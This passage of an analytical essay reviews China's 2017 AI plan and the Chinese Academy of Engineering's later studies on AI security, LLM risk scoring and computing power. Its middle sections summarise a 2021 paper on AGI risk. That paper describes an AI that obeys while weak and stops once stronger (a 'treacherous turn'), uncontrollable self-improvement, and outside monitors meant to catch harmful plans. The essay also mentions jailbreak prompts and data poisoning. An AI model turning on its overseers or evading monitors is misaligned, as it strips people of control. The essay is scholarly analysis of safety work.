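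The 2020 call, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, still lists the five directions as the project's overall framework, but it groups the work into theory, shared technologies, sensors and chips, and applications. It has 22 tasks and a central budget of about 560 million yuan, or roughly 80 million dollars, for projects lasting three to five years. Teams working on shared technologies or applications had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state.

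This was a modest sum for a country that wanted to lead the world. MIT Technology Review had reported that the government had pledged to invest about 15 billion dollars in AI by 2018, but this was probably a misunderstanding. The Internet Plus programme had aimed for an AI *market* of around 100 billion yuan by that year, roughly the same amount.

The 2020 tasks ranged from a car that shares control with its driver to software that marks school exams. One was to build a system that warns of social risks by combining 100,000 public information sources in more than 20 languages. Another was to build general language models with the help of knowledge graphs, much as Pan would have recommended, although none of his directions had covered language separately. One open-ended task on machine learning was restricted to project leaders born in 1980 or later, whereas the academy's study had been the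 work of senior researchers.

A separate task on safety covered testing AI systems, defending them against attacks and proving mathematically that they behave as intended. Teams had to carry out such proofs for at least three common types of deep-learning model with a million or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented that year, had 175 billion. The task treated safety as reliability and resistance to tampering, and did not address the possibility of an AI system with harmful aims of its own.

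The Strategic Advisory Committee left little public record of its work. Ben Murphy, who compiled the members' profiles for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found press reports of only one event after the launch that the whole committee attended, a conference on 15 February 2019 held by the office of 15 ministries and commissions that promotes the plan. Members may also have advised officials privately or in small groups. The committee included people whom the academy's study had left out, such as executives from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. The Ministry of Education (2018) also made Pan chief of the advisory group for its own AI experts.

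In June 2020 Pan and other participants gave their view of the plan in "Towards a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China", an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Many of the authors had worked on the plan at various stages, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI*. Synced dates the plan from 2015 to 2030, which makes sense only if the academy's study counts as its beginning. A young scientists' association guided by a Shanghai government commission organised the article, according to *A Panorama of AI in China* from USTC, the university of one of the lead authors.

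The article reports that the science ministry had set up 15 company-led open innovation platforms, with Baidu responsible for self-driving and Tencent for medical imaging. It lists a shortage of talent, an immature industry and unsolved ethical problems as the main obstacles. The article usefully shows what the planners thought they were doing, but it is hardly an independent assessment.

### Whether the plan made general intelligence a goal

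Some analysts see the 2017 plan as the start of a Chinese state drive for artificial general intelligence. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Johnson (2025) argues, based on two phrases, that the plan made "generalizable intelligence" a core research target.

One of them, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, comes at the end of the item on big-data intelligence. Johnson translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The word for "general" (通用) may modify "artificial intelligence", which would make the phrase about AGI, or it may modify "models", in which case the drafters only wanted mathematics that serves many kinds of AI. DigiChina's "common AI data models" is closer to this weaker meaning. Johnson is also inconsistent, because he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet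 use the term 通用人工智能, but the phrase he quotes contains it.

His other phrase, about explainable AI with strong generalization, resembles Pan's. In machine learning, a system generalizes if it works well on examples it wasn't trained on. A program that can only read X-rays still generalizes if it reads them correctly at a new hospital.

Li's briefing is strong evidence against Johnson's reading. Li distinguished the plan's "new generation" from strong AI (强人工智能), which he said would come close to human intelligence and needed breakthroughs in brain science. He said strong AI was generally expected around 2050, which is 20 years after the plan ends. None of the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions AGI.

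Some evidence does support Johnson. The drafters hoped for hybrid systems whose learning and reasoning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and in January 2017 Pan co-wrote a review of big-data intelligence that openly named AGI as a research direction. Some of the people behind the plan were interested in AGI, and the plan allowed them to pursue it, but the State Council did not adopt it as a goal in 2017.

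Johnson's evidence from later years is stronger. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022) is a draft call for proposals for the national AI project, from about half a year before ChatGPT. Its first task covers theories, algorithms and chips for "more general" AI (更为通用的人工智能).

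## The academy's later advice on AI, 2018 to 2026

The academy continued to study AI after it accepted Pan's project in April 2018. Its name appears on four kinds of output, which differ a good deal in how far they represent the academy:

- Studies that the academy commissions, such as Pan's.
- Papers that researchers publish from those studies. A funding note gives the project's title and number.
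- Other papers in the academy's journals, where the academy is only the publisher.
- Statements that members make in their own names.

Papers from commissioned studies are by far the easiest of these for outsiders to read. They show what a study team was thinking, but a funding note doesn't prove that the academy endorsed the conclusions or that any leader saw them.

### Intelligent manufacturing

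In July 2016, while Pan's groups were still working, the academy began a commissioned study of manufacturing with the industry ministry and two other bodies. Several hundred academicians and experts took part. Zhou Ji, the academy's president, summarised the results in a set of slides, *走向新一代智能制造* (2018).

Zhou divides intelligent manufacturing into three stages. In digital manufacturing, software takes over part of the work of sensing, deciding and controlling machines, using knowledge supplied by experts. In networked manufacturing, companies also connect people, processes and data through the internet, as in Germany's "Industry 4.0". In the new-generation, or intelligent, stage, the software learns and builds up knowledge of its own, a change Zhou compares to teaching someone to fish instead of giving them a fish.

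Western countries went through the three stages one after another. Most Chinese companies had not finished even the digital stage, so Zhou wanted them to work on all three at once, with networked manufacturing widespread by 2025 and intelligent manufacturing by 2035. Companies could not skip the digital stage entirely, because a learning system needs data from digital machines, so Zhou told them to do their digital "make-up lessons" (补课) along the way.

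His scheme of people, information systems and machines closely resembles Pan's human, cyber and physical worlds, and like Pan, he relies on hybrid intelligence with a person in the loop. He expected AI to progress from "weak" to "strong" and mentioned no danger from this in the slides.

### One project for two worries

In March 2019 the academy launched a major consulting project (2019-ZD-01) on the security and independent control of new-generation AI. The date comes from Zhu and Wang's *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, one of the project papers that *Strategic Study of CAE* published together in June 2021.

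The project's title combines the worry that AI may fail, come under attack or cause harm with the worry that China depends on foreign chips and software. The Chinese term for independent control, 自主可控, refers to domestic control of supply and know-how, not to operators' control of an AI system. The two worries overlap because a foreign chip or program may contain a hidden weakness that an attacker can use, but they are otherwise largely separate. A country could make all its own chips and still build an AI system that it couldn't control.

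Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021) examined China's dependence on foreign technology in *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence*, another paper from the project. They judged that Chinese companies could design AI chips at close to the best international level but had trouble making them. Manufacturing was two generations behind, and the main gap was in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chip designers also depended on foreign tools, and most companies used foreign open-source frameworks, the software for building and training neural networks. Much of the paper's evidence comes from market reports, and they give no source for the two-generation estimate. However, the American export controls that began in 2022 have confirmed the general worry about dependence.

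Gao Lei and colleagues recommended dedicated national research projects, Chinese open-source platforms and early government use of domestic products. They set 2035 as the date by which China should lead the world overall in AI hardware and software and become a main centre of AI innovation. The State Council's 2017 plan had set 2030 for much the same goals. Gao and colleagues did not explain the extra five years, and may have adopted the date from the Party's newer long-term targets.

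Zhu and Wang use "security" in another sense, content security, which includes protecting information from theft and tampering and making sure it meets political, legal and moral requirements. Their examples of harmful content include "reactionary" material, gambling and spam. AI makes the problem worse by producing convincing fakes, but they also want to use it to check content automatically, so part of this project on AI security was about using AI for censorship.

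### The 2021 paper on the risks of general AI

The same project funded *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its seven authors include the computer scientist Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who had led the cross-media group in Pan's study. They define AGI as one system that can handle all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and expect it to have consciousness and values, which may be very different from those of people. They complain that Chinese researchers and companies give little attention to making it safe.

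They name three sources of risk, with very uneven support.

**Unexplainable models.** If a medical system can't show which of a patient's features led to its diagnosis, a doctor can judge its reliability only from statistics, and no one can be sure that nothing has interfered with it. The paper cites research on existing networks, including work on image generators that leave out difficult objects and on attacks that fool image-recognition systems. It suggests that a future brain-like machine might have similar weaknesses, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

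**Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The evidence consists of real accidents. A European rocket launch failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. In the "flash crash" on Wall Street, a false assumption in the software led to losses of more than a trillion dollars, according to the paper. The market recovered most of that the same day. These cases show that a small fault can do enormous damage, but they involved conventional software, so they are better evidence about engineering in general than about AGI.

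**Uncontrollable autonomous consciousness** is the risk that a self-developing system, whose first version people would control, might then design its own rules for evolving, improve itself repeatedly and become impossible for people to understand. No experiment or case supports this argument. It also overemphasizes consciousness, since a capable system with the wrong goal could be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

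The paper assesses these risks by looking at capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, Liu and colleagues borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and computers are a rising sea. The higher the land, the harder the skill is for a machine. The critical point comes when the sea covers AI design, because people would no longer be writing the algorithms.

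On motivation, they borrow the idea of a "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. People can control a weak AI system, but once it is stronger than they are, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. Good behaviour in early tests is therefore poor evidence of later reliability if the system can work out its own strategies. The reasoning is sound, but the authors offer no scale, threshold or test for any of the three, so what they call an assessment system is closer to a list of questions.

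Their countermeasures include:

- Explaining AI through brain science, mathematics and research on systems that learn how to learn.
- Checking every single action against explicit rules, because the network that holds the system's values is too complex to constrain directly.
- Monitoring sequences of actions from outside and interrupting the system when they depart from acceptable values.
- Setting standards for models, training methods, data and safety.
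- Shaping the system's motives and giving it human values.
- Sharing research internationally and training more specialists.

The outside monitor is probably the most useful of these, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look innocent, and a rule for single actions would miss it. The standards are less convincing as safety measures, since those for models and training would mainly make AI faster to train and easier to reproduce. A firm mathematical guarantee was also a long way off. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a general survey that Huang Tiejun co-wrote for the academy's flagship journal, had found no mature way to verify large modern networks.

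On motives and values, Liu and colleagues mostly explain why the available methods fall short. A machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Improving a system that already has good motives may damage them. Copying the way people acquire values would require simulating a whole brain. Liu and colleagues also contradict themselves by hoping that learning to learn will help AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do, just after listing autonomous consciousness as a source of danger.

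They nevertheless conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome if AI reaches an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself. They want people to set the initial conditions so that the explosion stays under control, and do not propose stopping AI development.

This differs greatly from Pan's 2016 paper and its 60-year forecast. Liu and colleagues give no date for AGI, but they expect that within 20 years scientists will have analysed brains in enough detail to design new networks, and that the resulting machines could run AGI. They also report that other Chinese scientists think AGI is decades away, and that one advises against actively pursuing it. Gao Wen co-wrote the paper, which shows that the concern had reached the senior people around Pan. It is unknown whether the project's recommendations to the leadership included it.

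### Scoring the risks of language models

*Strategic Study of CAE* returned to AI risk in its second issue of 2026, with papers on new risks in cyberspace. The three discussed here came out of commissioned studies, according to their funding notes, but the notes are inconsistent about which studies. Two papers give the same project number with different project titles, and the Chinese and English versions of the third swap the titles of its two projects.

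That third paper is *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its last author is Fang Binxing, an academician known abroad as a chief designer of China's internet filtering system. The paper divides risks by what triggers them. Internal risks arise from the model itself, without an attacker. They are false statements, bias, poorly understood limits and leaks of private information. Application risks require an outsider to attack or misuse the model, for example by poisoning its training data or writing a prompt that gets round its restrictions.

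Jia and colleagues built this scheme from cases in research papers, technical reports and a database of AI incidents. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in a "risk label card" with ten headings for each case, and software compared their answers. Three human experts reviewed only the cards on which the models clearly disagreed. The team kept 523 cards, dated from January 2021 to December 2024, of which 255 showed internal risks and 268 application risks.

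In a trial on 100 cases, a standard measure of agreement was 0.89 with this method, compared with 0.74 for people working alone. Higher agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because no expert sees the card if all six models make the same mistake.

The scoring method adapts DREAD, an older scheme for rating software threats by five factors. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 9. Jia and colleagues demonstrate it on a study in which researchers had asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common drugs.

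| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 9 | Some answers could lead to serious injury or death |
| Affected users | 9 | People all over the world use the search engine |
| Reproducibility | 7 | The errors recur in systematic testing |
| Exploitability | 8 | Any patient can trigger one with an ordinary question |
| Discoverability | 6 | The answers look professional, so errors are hard to spot |

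The factors then combine into two numbers, with weights that experts chose by comparing the factors in pairs:

Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

An impact of 9 counts as "severe" and a likelihood of 7.2 as "frequent", which together make a high risk.

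The result is reasonable, but Jia and colleagues misreport the figures in their example. They write that only 54 percent of the 500 answers agreed with scientific consensus and that 22 percent could cause severe harm or death. In the original study, those percentages apply to 20 answers that the researchers had picked out because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky. One lethal answer is enough to justify the damage score, but the reproducibility score looks too high.

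Discoverability is a deeper problem. It makes sense for discoverability to raise the score of an attack, because a flaw that is easy to find is more dangerous. But a false medical answer does more harm when nobody notices the error. Jia and colleagues recognise this when they discuss false statements, yet under their formula the likelihood would drop from 7.2 to 6.2 if the chatbot's errors were almost impossible to spot and discoverability fell to 1.

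The authors also removed the "catastrophic" level of impact from the risk matrix they started from. They argue that language models still run in controlled conditions and behave predictably, and that catastrophic risks are so improbable and uncertain that specialists should assess them separately, outside ordinary regulation. None of their nine classes of risk covers a model that pursues its own aims or resists control. Their cases stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks alone became common, so the cards could hardly have recorded much of this behavior anyway.

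They advise the government to pass a law on AI, build a national platform for filtering content and auditing models, and hold regular attack-and-defence exercises. The strictest measures would apply to high-risk uses such as medicine, the courts and critical infrastructure.

### Resilience and computing power

Fang also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of technical research from another academy project. It defines resilience as four abilities, which can be illustrated with a self-driving car (the example is not from the review). Robustness would keep the car on the road in fog, and defensibility would stop a hacker from misleading its cameras. Recoverability would restore it after a fault, and evolvability would let it learn from the experience and do better next time.

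Li Mohan and colleagues find that researchers have concentrated on robustness and defence and neglected recovery and evolution. Some ways of training a robust model take more than ten times the resources of ordinary training, and often make the model less accurate. Li and colleagues call for realistic tests that combine several kinds of failure, and for more work on large models.

Evolvability is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper on AGI. Li Mohan and colleagues want models to adjust their own structure and training goals as conditions change, which is close to the self-directed evolution that Liu and colleagues had feared. They do ask for this to remain safe, explainable and within ethical limits, and concede that research on those limits is inadequate. One of their diagrams shows a more direct safeguard, a "safety hoop" (保险箍) that detects abnormal behaviour and shuts the system down.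 The hoop is a way to keep control of a machine, but the danger in the diagram comes from a person who has tricked a robot into attacking someone.

The third paper, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, continues the work on foreign dependence. One of its authors works at the academy's own strategic consulting centre. "High-density" computing means getting as much useful computation as possible from a given amount of space, energy and money. China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, more than any other country, but the authors identify five obstacles to running such models securely:

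- Foreign governments can cut off advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- Memory and the links between chips are too slow to keep the processors busy.
- Chinese AI software is incomplete and relies heavily on foreign tools.
- Dense computing needs a great deal of electricity and cooling.
- Chips and software may contain back doors or other weaknesses.

Wang Zhihong and colleagues recommend a concentrated effort on chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, compulsory quotas for domestic parts, and security inspections for the foreign chips that China can't yet replace. They also hope that connecting many computing centres will compensate for weaker individual chips. That could work, but it would probably use more electricity, which they already list as an obstacle. Five years after Gao Lei and colleagues wrote, China still depended on foreign manufacturing equipment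 and software. Wang and colleagues again use "controllable" technology to mean control over supply.

### The academy and its members in 2026

In 2026 Ya-Qin Zhang, a foreign member of the academy and founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, gave a much plainer warning about loss of control in his own name. He and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell had started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement participants signed at the fifth meeting, in London in April.

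The signatories expected people with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They called for legally binding rules on testing the most capable models before release, and for delays where necessary. They also warned of losing control over increasingly autonomous AI. They described systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, which is hard to reconcile with the controlled and predictable models that Jia and colleagues describe. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford research group organised the meeting, and Zhang took part in a personal capacity, so his participation was not advice from the academy.

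The academy's own publication that spring was more optimistic. Every year since 2017, the academy has issued a *Global Engineering Fronts* report, which uses papers, patents and science news to identify active areas of research and development. The March 2026 edition lists 189 fronts, 74 of them closely related to AI, according to Li (2026), in *Report highlights AI driving leap in global engineering fronts*. One is building groups of AI agents that work together. The high count shows that AI has spread through engineering, but it doesn't show that the academy wants the state to support AI. Yang Baofeng, a medical researcher and academician, commented in his own name that AI still plays a supporting role and that laboratory experiments remain essential.

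In July 2026 the academy got a new president, Zhang Yuzhuo, an energy engineer who led the construction of a plant that turns coal into liquid fuel. The Beijing News lists five vice presidents, whose fields include aviation, spacecraft materials, chemical engineering and vaccines. Among them, Chen Jie's work is the closest to AI. It covers control engineering and the coordination of unmanned systems, which Pan had made one of his five directions.
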